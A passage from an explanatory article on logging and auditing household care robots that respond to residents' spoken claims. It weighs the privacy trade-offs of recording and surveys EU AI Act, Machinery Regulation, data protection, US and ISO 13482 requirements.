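As a compromise, the robot could keep only the last minute or two of sound and images, and save a clip when a claim conflicts with a reading or an accident happens. This would miss false claims that no sensor contradicted. If the residents agree, the robot could also save a small random sample, which would give a fairer estimate of how often people are right. It could delete the audio once someone has confirmed the transcript, though an investigator could then no longer check the speaker's tone or hesitation. Most paired tests need no recordings from homes, because auditors can run them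 in a test kitchen with actors.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and requires their makers to test them, but these duties do not yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 caused the delay, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or employment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

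The later date is more relevant for robots, but not every robot will count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also lists machinery as a special case under the amended law, so the Act's general logging rules may not apply directly to robots.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer to what an investigator needs. For machines whose behaviour can change through learning, it requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But if the planner that processes speech is not part of the safety system, a robot could record that its safety program stopped the arm without recording what the resident had said. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances, so it might cover a robot in a care home but not the same robot in a private kitchen.

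EU data protection law, however, allows companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. A robot maker that wants to store kitchen audio for a year would have to justify both recording the audio and keeping it that long.

In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remotely assisting driverless cars, so each company chooses what it records and reviews.

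ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers harm from a robot's wrong decisions as well as physical hazards such as collisions. Like the EU rules, it does not require a paired test of true and false spoken claims. A care home that wants one would have to ask for it in the purchase contract, along with separate results for reassurances and warnings.
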